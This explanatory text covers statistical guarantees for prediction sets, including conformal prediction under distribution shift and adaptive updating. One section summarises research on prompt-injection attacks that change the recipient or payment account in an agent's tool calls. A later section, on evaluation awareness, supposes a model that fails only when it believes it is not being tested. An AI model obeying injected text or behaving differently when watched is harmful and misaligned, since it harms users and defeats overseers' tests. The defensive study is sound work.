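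Vovk tested this on a standard collection of emails with a target error rate of 5%, averaging over eight random splits with 999 calibration messages each. With a single threshold, the error rate was 3.64% for genuine email and 9.06% for spam. Using a separate threshold for each label brought the rates to 5.10% and 5.15%, but the share of prediction sets containing both labels rose from 0.41% to 1.15%.

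Separate calibration guarantees coverage only for the groups the developer chose. In the same experiment, the single-threshold filter was wrong on 6.70% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% of those with many. Calibrating by label does not guarantee coverage for either group.

Each group also needs enough calibration cases of its own. The table gives the smallest number that allows a finite threshold. The last row divides δ = 0.05 equally among ten groups.

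| Guarantee | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage in one group | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| Coverage in one group, with 95% confidence | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| Coverage in ten groups at once, with 95% confidence | 51 | 104 | 528 |

At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the group's highest calibration score, so the prediction sets may be very large. Vovk suggests at least about 100 cases in a typical group. With 100 cases and α = 0.1, coverage in the group averages 90.1%, but it falls below about 85% for one calibration set in twenty. A hospital that samples patients at random needs about 10,000 labelled cases to get 100 from a group that makes up 1% of its patients.

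### Overlapping groups and weighted coverage

A patient can be over 70, diabetic and treated at a particular clinic. A hospital that calibrated separately for every combination of 20 such yes-or-no attributes would need about a million thresholds. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed a method that avoids this separate calibration, and Duchi describes and extends their method.

Their starting point is that exact input-conditional coverage of 1 − α is equivalent to

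E[ w(X) · ( 1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α) ) ] = 0 for every bounded function w

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. If w is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the equation says that coverage in that group is exactly 1 − α. No method can guarantee the equation for every w, but it is possible to guarantee it for a chosen family, such as all weighted sums of d group indicators.

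The threshold then varies with the input. In the simplest version, it is the sum of one fitted number for each group the patient belongs to. The developer chooses these numbers to minimize a total penalty over the calibration cases. Each case adds α for each unit by which the threshold is above its score, or 1 − α for each unit by which the threshold is below it. If more than a share α of a group's cases scored above the threshold, raising that group's number would reduce the total penalty. At the minimum, the share of cases scoring above the threshold is therefore about α in every group, even when groups overlap.

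Gibbs and colleagues repeat the fit for each new case and trial label, as in full conformal prediction. A randomised version has coverage of exactly 1 − α in each chosen group, averaged over calibration sets, but the calculations can be slow. Duchi analyses the cheaper split version, which fits the threshold once. With high probability over the calibration set, every nonnegative w in the family, scaled so that its largest value is 1, satisfies

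weighted coverage ≥ 1 − α − c · √( ( α(1 − α) / E[w(X)] ) · ( d · ln n / n ) )

up to smaller terms, where c is an unspecified constant. For a group, E[w(X)] is its share p of the population. The error therefore depends on p · n, the expected number of calibration cases in the group, and grows with the number of groups.

Duchi shows that this rate is the best possible for weighted coverage in general, but it is not a usable certificate. With 20 groups that each make up 5% of the population, 10,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the margin would be about 18 percentage points even if c were 1. If the groups do not overlap, calibrating a separate threshold for each group on its 500 cases gives a margin of about 4 points for all 20 at once, at 95% confidence. The weighted method is therefore more useful when groups overlap too much to calibrate separately.

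Other methods try to even out coverage without defining groups. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides them into those that improve the score and those that adapt the threshold to the input. The first kind includes conformal intervals built from estimated percentiles. The second includes localised methods, which give more weight to calibration cases similar to the new one. Basic localisation loses the marginal guarantee, but a version that centres the weights on a random point near the new input restores it.

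Min and colleagues trace uneven coverage to errors in the estimated score, the limited number of calibration cases, and a mismatch that would remain even with a perfect score and unlimited data. For example, if every interval has the same width but some patients' stays are harder to predict than others, more calibration data will not make the coverage equal.

### Bounds that hold for most inputs

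A weaker aim is to guarantee some level of coverage for most inputs without identifying which. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives two bounds of this kind. Let s be the share of inputs that the bound may leave out. By Markov's inequality, at least a share 1 − s of inputs have coverage of at least

1 − α/s

This applies the earlier limit on a group's risk to the worst-covered share s of inputs. With α = 0.05 and s = 0.1, it guarantees only that nine inputs in ten have at least 50% coverage. The bound is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it guarantees nothing when s is α or smaller.

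The second bound uses Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, and the variance V of coverage across inputs. At least a share 1 − s of inputs have coverage of at least

1 − α − √( V(1 − s)/s )

Colombo estimated the variance V for four conformal methods on four datasets at α = 0.05 and got averages between 0.007 and 0.015. With V = 0.009, the bound guarantees about 66% coverage for nine inputs in ten. Without an estimate, a developer has to use the largest possible variance, α(1 − α), and the guaranteed coverage drops to 30%, which is lower than Markov's inequality guarantees.

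The 66% figure assumes no error in estimating V, as do Colombo's experiments. His theorem includes that error. With 1,000 evaluation cases and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone adds about 0.13 to V, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing that term to 0.009 would take about 205,000 cases, and the guarantee would then be about 55%, barely better than Markov's. The calculation also assumes a perfect estimate of the coverage at each input, although Colombo acknowledges that no finite sample can guarantee a limit on that estimate's error without further assumptions. A sharper inequality might reduce the sampling term but would not remove the need for such assumptions. For now, V is more useful for comparing methods than for certifying them.

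### Measuring uneven coverage

Developers can also test for uneven coverage directly, by training a classifier to predict from the input whether a test case is covered (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*). If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better in the long run than always predicting a 90% chance of coverage. A classifier that does better on held-out cases is therefore evidence of uneven coverage.

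The recommended measure estimates the average absolute difference between the coverage at an input and the target. It uses a classifier that only has to sort inputs into those with coverage above 90% and those below. In the two-group hospital, a perfect classifier would separate easy patients from hard ones. Coverage is 4.4 points above the target for easy patients and 40 points below it for hard patients, so the measure is 0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 40, or about 8 points. A classifier that confuses the groups gives a lower value, so the measure is never too high, apart from sampling error.

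Older diagnostics compare coverage across preset clusters of inputs or search for the slice of inputs with the lowest coverage. Braun and colleagues compared these with their own on simulated data with eight input variables, only one of which affected how hard the label was to predict. They used 1,500 test cases to evaluate ordinary conformal sets, whose coverage differed from the 90% target by 9.8 points on average, and ideal sets, which had 90% coverage at every input.

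| Diagnostic | Ordinary sets | Ideal sets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-based measure | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average gap across clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst slice | 74% | 79% |

The cluster-based measure did not detect the problem because the clusters mixed easy and hard cases. The worst-slice search indicated a problem even for the ideal sets, because among many slices some have low coverage by chance. Picking the worst slice makes coverage look too low, much as picking the top model on a leaderboard makes its performance look too high, so a developer who finds a bad group by searching should check it on fresh data.

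A low value on the classifier-based measure does not prove that coverage is even, since a better classifier might find a pattern the first one missed. The measure is also an average, so a small group with very poor coverage hardly changes it. In tests on 12 real datasets, methods designed to even out coverage had the smallest deviations, but reducing them often required larger prediction sets.

### Separate risk budgets for tool calls

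The α/p limit also applies to risk control for language-model agents, which act through tool calls such as sending an email or making a payment. Each call has several fields. Text from a web page may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should not change the recipient or the account to be paid. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which hidden instructions in such text change a field against the user's wishes. A detector scores each field for signs of outside influence, and the system lets the field through if the score is below a threshold. The loss is 1 if the system lets through a changed field and 0 otherwise.

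In the paper's data, about 12% of fields were target fields, which determine where an action goes. A 1% limit on the average loss over all fields therefore allows a risk as high as about 8% for target fields. Guaranteeing 1% for them from the average loss alone requires keeping the average below 0.12%. On one benchmark, a system with a 10% limit on the average loss had an overall loss of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

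Rahman and colleagues instead apply conformal risk control separately to each role a field can play, such as target, credential or content. As with other groups, the smallest limit they can set for a role with n calibration fields is 1/(n + 1). They had 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% limit. But they had at most 22 credential fields in any split, so they pooled credentials with other high-risk roles. The guarantee then covers the pool and not credentials alone. They estimate that certifying credentials at 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 credential fields, in line with the 299 in the table above.

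Across six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the risk for target fields was at most 0.3%, under a 1% limit. In a comparison based on recorded runs, the defence reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 35.1% to 9.9% when it rejected every flagged call, and to 25.2% when it replaced flagged values with trusted ones where possible. The guarantee doesn't cover other failures, such as choosing the wrong tool.

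The risk for a role is still an average over attacked and untouched fields. The benchmarks included attacks on 85–94% of the target fields, so the average was close to the risk for attacked fields. If attackers targeted only 1% of fields in real use, a system could meet a 1% limit while letting every attack through. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe calibrating on attacked fields alone, which limits the share of attacks that get through no matter how common attacks are.

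## What distribution shift does to the guarantees

A guarantee on an average over all cases depends on the mix of cases. In the two-group hospital, overall coverage is 90% because only a tenth of the patients are complicated. If the hospital becomes a referral centre and half its patients are complicated, coverage falls to 0.5 × 94.4% + 0.5 × 50%, or about 72%, even though the model, the threshold and the coverage within each group stay the same.

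A difference like this between the calibration data and the cases seen in deployment is a distribution shift. In this section, P is the distribution of the calibration cases and Q that of the deployment cases.

Every proof so far contains a step that requires P and Q to be the same. The test-set bound treats the number of errors as binomial, and if the test cases come from P, the chance of an error on each case is the risk under P. Suppose the hospital tested its prediction sets on 1,000 patients from the old mix and counted 100 misses. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate, about 11.7%, is correct for the old mix, but the miss rate in the new mix is 28%. PAC bounds for trained predictors allow for the search over candidates, but they also compare the error on cases from P with the risk under P.

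Conformal prediction requires the new score to be equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. The true labels of complicated patients tend to score high, so when these patients become more common, the new score lands in the top ranks too often. Conformal risk control fails at the matching step, which requires the new case to be equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. A larger calibration set from P would not help, because it would only measure the 90% coverage under P more precisely.

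### Kinds of shift

Which repairs are possible depends on what has changed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is, but not the relation of label to input | Complicated patients become more common |
| Label shift | How common each label is, but not what cases with that label look like | Influenza spreads, with its usual symptoms |
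| Changed relation | Which label goes with a given input | A new virus causes the symptoms that used to mean influenza |
| Dependence over time | How cases are linked to one another | Patients arrive in outbreaks |
| Selective labelling | Which cases get a label | Only patients with worrying scans have a biopsy |

Unlabelled records from the new period can reveal a covariate shift, but they may not reveal a change in the relation between inputs and labels, because the distribution of inputs can stay the same.

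Dependence between cases can lower coverage even if every case has the same distribution. Suppose the hospital calibrates in one month for use in the next, and each month's patients are all routine with probability 0.9 and all complicated otherwise. Each patient is complicated with probability 0.1, as before. In the extreme case, a threshold set on routine patients never covers complicated ones, and a threshold set on complicated patients always covers routine ones. Coverage is then 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 83%.

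Selective labelling causes only a covariate shift if doctors decide whom to biopsy from the recorded input alone. If they also act on suspicions that aren't in the record, labelled patients are sicker than unlabelled patients with the same record, so the relation between input and label also differs between the two groups.

The distribution Q of new cases can also depend on the data already collected. For example, a laboratory may use a model fitted to past experiments to choose the next one, so different past results would have led to a different choice. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this feedback covariate shift. Weights designed for standard covariate shift, where Q is fixed in advance, do not apply.

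### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repair the rank argument with the likelihood ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities (or densities) of input x under P and Q. In the hospital, the ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for routine patients and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for complicated ones.

Suppose an observer sees all n + 1 cases but does not know which one is new. If case i is the new one, the inputs have probability q(x_i) times the product of p(x_j) over the other cases. This equals w(x_i) times the product of p over all the cases, which is the same whichever case is new. The label probabilities are also the same, because a covariate shift does not change them. Therefore

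Pr(case i is the new one) = w(x_i) / ( w(x_1) + … + w(x_{n+1}) )

Without a shift, every ratio is 1 and this probability is 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary proof. With a shift, the developer gives each case its weight w(x_i) and chooses the lowest threshold for which the cases above it have at most a fraction α of the total weight. The new case counts as above the threshold, because its true score is unknown. Marginal coverage is then at least 1 − α under Q.

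For 900 routine and 100 complicated calibration patients, the weights add up to 900 × 5/9 + 100 × 5 = 1,000. If the new patient is complicated, the total is 1,005. With α = 0.1, patients with a combined weight of up to 100.5 may score above the threshold. The new patient counts for 5 of that, which leaves 95.5 for the calibration patients. About 50 patients from each group score above the old threshold, with a combined weight of 278, so the threshold has to rise. If no routine patient scores above the new threshold, up to 19 complicated patients may.

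The restored 90% is still an average, now over the new mix. A hospital that instead calibrates each group separately gets at least 90% coverage in each group, and therefore in any mix of the two, without needing to know the ratio. The weighted-coverage equation in the previous section generalises this, because its weight w can be the likelihood ratio between the new and old input distributions. Exact coverage for a family of weights therefore protects against the corresponding family of covariate shifts. For the same reason, the theorem that rules out exact coverage at every input also rules out useful protection against every covariate shift.

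Weighting makes the threshold depend heavily on a few cases. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the squared weights add up to 900 × 25/81 + 100 × 25 ≈ 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,778 = 360. With these 1,000 weighted cases, coverage varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 360 unweighted cases.

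This formula is a rule of thumb, and it can overstate precision when errors fall mostly on heavily weighted cases. Suppose the new threshold misses 1% of routine patients and 19% of complicated ones. The weighted error rate then varies as much as an unweighted rate from only about 220 cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They used a quarter of the data to fit a linear regression and a quarter to calibrate it, then drew test cases from the rest, favouring certain inputs. Over 5,000 random splits with a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases on average without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%. This weighted coverage varied more between splits than ordinary coverage had without the shift, and the smaller effective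 sample size closely accounted for the difference.

The same approach works for label shift, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook. The weights then depend on labels instead of inputs. Since the new case's label is unknown, the developer tries each possible label in turn, using that label's weight.

### When the ratio is unknown or very large

In practice, the developer must estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs, which requires no new labels. If the classifier gives input x a probability p̂ of coming from Q, the estimated ratio is proportional to p̂/(1 − p̂), and the unknown constant cancels out of the weights. In the wing-noise experiment, ratios estimated by logistic regression and by random forests (averages of many decision trees) both gave average coverage of 91.0%. But the experiment had only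 five input variables, and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

The random forests sometimes gave an input a probability of exactly 1, which makes its weight infinite, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Doing so alters the ratio on which the guarantee depends.

A very large ratio can make even a correct output useless. With α = 0.1, if a new case holds more than a tenth of the total weight, its threshold is infinite and its prediction set contains every label. In the hospital example, this happens when the ratio exceeds about 111. If a hospital that has only treated adults starts to treat children, the ratio for children is infinite, and we cannot estimate how the model performs on children by weighting adult records.

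The ratio is easier to estimate when it depends on fewer unknown quantities. Tibshirani and colleagues describe two hospitals with different shares of patients who have a certain sensitive attribute. If patients with the attribute are otherwise alike in both hospitals, and so are patients without it, the ratio depends only on the two shares. The second hospital can then report its share instead of releasing each patient's sensitive data.

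### Guarantees for one calibration set under shift

Weighted conformal prediction gives only a one-level guarantee. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) obtain a two-level guarantee by rejection sampling. They keep each calibration case with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest value of the ratio w(x), and discard the rest. The kept cases are independent draws from Q, so the exact binomial calculation applies to them.

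In the hospital example b is 5, so the method keeps every complicated patient and each routine patient with probability 1/9, which leaves about 100 from each group. With 200 cases, the rank for 90% coverage with 95% confidence is 188, so at most 12 of the remaining patients may score above the threshold. On average, the method keeps a share 1/b of the calibration set. Here that is 200 cases, compared with an effective sample size of 360. The same procedure can repair a test-set bound.

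If the developer knows only an interval for each weight, the method assumes the worst case, using the upper end for cases that the prediction sets miss and the lower end for cases they cover. The overall failure probability is then at most the sum of the failure probabilities allowed for the intervals and for the binomial limit. To compute the intervals, Park and colleagues divide the inputs into ten bins and assume that the two distributions vary smoothly within each. They leave rigorous estimation of this smoothness to future work, so the guarantee depends on an unverified assumption.

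They tested the method on images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, training on all the styles and deploying on one. They also calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on distorted ones. The table shows the average error for a target of 10%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The strict-target method ignores the individual weights and aims for an error of α/b under P, which guarantees an error of at most α under Q.

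| Deployment images | No correction | Weighted conformal | Strict target α/b | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 6.9% (6) | 9.7% (4) | 2.1% (24) | 6.7% (6) |
| Sketches | 14.2% (13) | 11.6% (19) | 2.0% (142) | 7.8% (40) |
| Infographics | 36.3% (36) | 11.4% (165) | 0% (345) | 7.8% (216) |
| Distorted ImageNet photographs | 12.7% (9) | 11.1% (67) | 0% (1,000) | 6.1% (36) |

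With correct weights, weighted conformal prediction would keep the average error at or below 10%, so the excess probably comes from errors in the estimated weights. Park and colleagues' method kept the error below the target in every test. But the underlying model misclassified 71% of infographics, so the method's prediction sets for them contained almost two-thirds of all the labels and gave little information about the correct one.

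For label shift, *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts the method by putting an interval around each label's weight. This is simpler because there is only one weight per label, so a classifier for ten diseases needs ten. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) instead adjusts the estimated error rate to account for the ratio also being estimated. It then uses a normal approximation, so its guarantee is only approximate in finite samples.

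Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, keep all n calibration cases and bound the coverage of weighted conformal prediction itself. If the ratio is at most B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error probability ≤ α + ( √( 2B · ln(4/δ) ) + 2C ) · √(B/n)

where C is an unspecified positive constant. With B = 5, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is already 47 percentage points if C is ignored. Getting that part of the margin down to five points would take about 88,000 cases, so the formula is not a practical certificate. It does show that the margin grows about in proportion to B when B is large. If the developer can bound only the average squared ratio, the margin grows with 1/δ instead of with the square root of a logarithm, which makes high confidence much more expensive.

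### Certifying or refusing

A system that may decline to answer can easily meet a limit on wrong answers by answering almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a requirement on how often the system answers. Its procedure issues a certificate only if it can certify both that at most a fraction α of the answers are wrong and that the system answers at least a fraction β of the questions it receives in deployment. Checking the error limit requires labelled calibration cases, but unlabelled deployment questions are enough to check the answer rate.

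In 1,024 simulated settings, a version with the true likelihood ratio issued certificates in 583, while a version that estimated the ratio issued them in only 8. Neither issued a false certificate in any simulation. In one setting, the first version needed 16,384 cases to certify every time and the second needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The versions also differ in other respects, so estimating the ratio accounts for only part of this increase. A baseline that treated its estimates as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 settings but failed significantly too often in 662 of them.

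The effective sample size poorly predicted how much labelled data was needed. In one family of simulations, its rank correlation with the number of labelled cases required was 0.03, while a similar measure computed only on the questions the system would answer had a correlation of 0.94.

Liu and colleagues then calibrated two language models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, for use on NewsQA, a set about news stories. A certificate required at most 10% wrong answers and at least 60% of questions answered. Their procedure issued no certificate in any of the 2,000 runs. Labels examined afterwards indicated that neither model could meet both requirements. At a 10% error rate, Llama-3-8B could have answered an estimated 5% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 21%. The baseline issued a certificate for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of the certified answers were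 wrong.

They also prove that some assumption about the ratio beyond an upper bound is necessary. Suppose the developer knows only that the ratio is at most some number B, where B is at least 2. For every sample size, there is a situation in which both requirements could be met with room to spare, but any valid procedure refuses at least half the time. The ratio can vary on too fine a scale to estimate from the data, so the developer cannot tell whether the model errs on the inputs that became more common.

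The practical version assumes that the ratio is constant within each of a few groups of inputs chosen in advance. In a simulation designed to violate this assumption, the procedure issued false certificates, and the data it used showed no sign of the problem.

### Limits based on distance

Another approach is to leave the method unchanged and limit how much coverage a shift can cost. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. In the two-group hospital the distance is 0.4, because the share of complicated patients rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and no event changes in probability by more than that. An error by a fixed predictor is one such event, so

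risk under Q ≤ risk under P + total variation distance

For the predictor with 30 errors in 1,000, this raises the 95% limit from 4.1% to 44.1%. A limit on the likelihood ratio is more useful here. If no case becomes more than five times as common, the risk is at most 5 × 4.1% = 20.5%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound for conformal prediction that allows any kind of shift, including dependence. For each calibration case i, let d_i be the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of cases and its distribution after case i and the new case trade places. Then

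coverage ≥ 1 − α − ( d_1 + … + d_n ) / (n + 1)

If the cases are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

In the hospital, a swap changes the probabilities only when one of the two patients is routine and the other complicated. The probability that case i is routine and the new case complicated falls from 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of the reverse rises from 0.05 to 0.45, so d_i is exactly 0.4. With 1,000 calibration patients, the bound guarantees coverage of about 50%, and actual coverage is 72%. The paper also gives a simpler upper limit on d_i for independent cases, 2 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.64, which would guarantee only 26% coverage.

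The gap between 50% and 72% arises because the inequality allows for the worst possible pattern of errors. If the prediction sets covered every routine patient and no complicated one, coverage would fall from 90% to exactly 50%. The inequality also holds when the distance is measured between the distributions of the scores instead of the full cases, and this distance can be much smaller. A change in the hospital's paper forms, for instance, does not increase it if the change has no effect on the scores.

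Barber and colleagues also let the developer weight the calibration cases, for example by giving recent cases more weight. Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights have to be fixed in advance. Suppose that the data drift steadily, so that d_i is 0.0002 for the most recent case and rises by 0.0002 with each earlier one. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound on the loss of coverage is 10 percentage points. If each case instead gets 99% of the weight of the case after it, the bound falls to 2 points, but the effective sample size falls to about 200. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted intervals stayed close to it.

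Fixed weights preserve the coverage guarantee if the cases are exchangeable, although they can widen the intervals. This guarantee does not extend to weights estimated from the data.

### Learning theory's bounds between domains

Learning theory has a similar bound for trained predictors, which grew out of work by Ben-David and colleagues in 2007. Every predictor h in a class H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + d_H + λ

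where R_P and R_Q are the risks under P and Q. The term d_H is the largest change between P and Q in how often two members of H disagree. The term λ is the lowest sum of the two risks, R_P(g) + R_Q(g), that any single predictor g in H achieves.

To see why, let g be the predictor that achieves λ. Under Q, h can be wrong only if g is wrong or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most d_H higher under Q than under P, and under P they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound. A developer who knows only the training error also has to add one of the earlier PAC margins to bound R_P(h).

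Disagreements between members of H are only some of the events that total variation considers, so d_H is never larger than the total variation distance between the input distributions. If H is simple enough, unlabelled samples can also bound d_H from above. But λ depends on the labels under Q. Suppose the inputs stay the same and every label flips between yes and no. Then d_H is 0, but any predictor that was right is now wrong, so λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. A bound based on the total variation distance between complete cases doesn't need λ because that distance already includes changes in the labels, so it also requires information about the labels under Q.

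### Why the distance itself cannot be certified

Without data from deployment, the deployment distribution Q could be anything, and the total variation distance could be 1. Unlabelled inputs from deployment rule out some possibilities, but they can't show whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, so the developer has to assume that it hasn't.

Samples alone cannot show that even the distance between the input distributions P and Q is small if the inputs vary continuously. Suppose Q puts all its probability on a trillion points drawn at random from P. A few thousand inputs from Q would look like inputs from P, but the distance between the two distributions is 1, because P gives those trillion points a probability of zero. A classifier that distinguishes the two samples shows that the distance is large. If a classifier fails to distinguish them, another might succeed,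 so the failure doesn't show that the distance is small.

Knowing the structure of the shift makes the task possible. If the hospital assumes that only the shares of routine and complicated patients can change, it can estimate the new mix from a few hundred unlabelled records. Barber and colleagues likewise call their bound meaningless when the distances are very large, and recommend it where the developer has some advance knowledge of how the data are likely to change. A rough idea, such as the expectation that recent cases resemble the next one most closely, is enough to choose the weights but not to calculate a guaranteed level of coverage.

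Labelled cases from deployment avoid the problem, but a hospital that has them may not need to know how far Q is from P. With 29 independent, labelled cases from Q, it can set a threshold with 90% coverage at 95% confidence, as in the section on coverage for a single calibration set.

### How much accuracy has been lost in practice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain these drops. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so even Hoeffding's margin is only about half a percentage point.

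Recht and colleagues concluded that models lost accuracy on the new test set because its images were slightly harder, and that accuracy depended on small details of how people had selected and cleaned the data. The pattern of losses doesn't fit the other explanation, that years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the original scores. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had the most opportunity to benefit from the tuning. They lost less than older models, and each point of improvement on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one. A test-set bound computed on the original images would have held for images collected in the same way, but not for the new images, even though they came from a careful attempt to repeat that process.

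Current models make far fewer errors on such images than these older classifiers, but the problem remains. In the 2026 NewsQA experiment, a language model answered questions of a familiar type from a different source, and its error rate with the thresholds applied was almost three times the target. Kotte's thresholds also usually missed their targets on a new dataset.

### When the system recognises a test

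A system can also cause a shift by behaving differently when it detects that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. It separates this ability from the tendency to act on the distinction, which is harder to measure.

Suppose a language model classifies 90% of test cases and 5% of real cases as tests. It never fails on cases it classifies as tests, and it fails on 20% of the others. Its failure rate is 0.1 × 20% = 2% in testing and 0.95 × 20% = 19% in use. With 20 failures in 1,000 test cases, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.9%. The calculation is correct, but more test cases of the same kind would only bring the limit closer to 2%.

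Current models have at least some of the necessary ability to distinguish tests from deployment. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which *EvalDetectBench* builds on, tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These figures depend on the details of the measurement, since *EvalDetectBench* found that the wording of the questions and which model wrote the transcripts both meaningfully affected the scores.

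Researchers have also detected the difference between test and deployment prompts in models' internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations, and the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' ability to distinguish the two grows with model size according to a power law, though its evidence comes from a few model families.

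An AUROC also sets a minimum for the total variation distance between test and deployment transcripts. If the distance is t, no method of telling the two kinds of transcript apart can have an AUROC above 1 − (1 − t)²/2. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.68. For a system with 90% coverage in testing, the distance-based bound would guarantee at most about 22% in deployment.

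Coverage would fall that far only if the errors were concentrated almost entirely in cases that do not look like tests. An ordinary shift, such as a change in the mix of patients, is unlikely to concentrate them this way. A model that behaves differently when a case looks like a test would produce this pattern, but none of these measurements shows that the models do so. If a model recognises a test but behaves as it otherwise would, its scores may still be exchangeable.

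Weighting could in principle correct for this kind of shift if the developer could read the model's belief reliably. In the example, cases the model believes are real would get a weight of 0.95/0.1 = 9.5, and the weighted failure rate would be the correct 19%. But the effective sample size would be only about 111, and a probe that often misreads the belief would give the wrong weights. If the model recognised every test, there would be no cases it believed were real, and so none to weight up. A safer approach is to label a random sample of the system's completed work in deployment, so that the model has no separate test to recognise.

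## Guarantees that are updated or monitored during use

A hospital can use labels collected in deployment as a fresh test set. It can also use each new label to adjust its prediction sets or to check whether a claimed error rate still holds. The last two uses allow the data to change over time, but their guarantees differ in kind from those described earlier.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, build the prediction set for case t at a working level α_t instead of the target level α. When the true label arrives, they set err_t to 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise, and update the level:

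α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t)

The step size γ is a positive number chosen in advance. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises the level by 0.001. One error therefore cancels nine successes, so the level stays steady when the error rate is 10%.

When we add up the updates over T cases, the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

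error rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

The level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. At 0 or below, the set contains every label, so it cannot miss and the level rises. At 1 or above, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and

|error rate − α| ≤ ( max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ ) / (γT)

For γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 0.91/(0.01 · T), or 91/T. This is about 0.09 after 1,000 cases and 0.009 after 10,000. The bound mostly allows for error rates below the 10% target. The error rate can exceed the target only if the level has fallen, and the level can fall by at most 0.11 from its start at 0.1. The error rate therefore lies between 0.9% and 11.1% after 1,000 cases, and between 9.1% and 10.1% after 10,000.

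When the hospital became a referral centre, its error rate rose from 10% to 28%. The stricter threshold from the previous section, which misses 1% of routine patients and 19% of complicated ones, restores 90% coverage in the new mix. In the old mix, that threshold would miss 2.8% of patients, so if the hospital keeps its old calibration scores, the working level has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.028. By the formula for the error rate, the hospital makes about 0.072/0.01, or seven, more errors during this fall than the target rate would give. Unlike weighting, updating the level does not require the hospital to know how the mix of patients has changed.

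With a larger step, the method adapts faster but the sets become erratic. With γ = 0.1, two errors in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next nine patients get sets containing every label. Later versions tune the step during use, so the developer need not know in advance how fast the data will change.

### Useless sets that meet the target

A procedure that returns every label for nine patients out of ten and no labels for the tenth has a long-run error rate of exactly 10%, but its sets are uninformative. Adaptive conformal inference comes close to this if the step size γ is large enough. With γ = 10, a success raises the level by 1 and an error lowers it by 9. Starting from 0.1, the method makes exactly one error in every ten cases, whatever the data. In each group of ten, one patient gets an ordinary prediction set and at least eight get every label. Yet after 1,000 cases,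 the bound on the gap between the observed error rate and 10% is about 0.001, more than 80 times tighter than with γ = 0.01.

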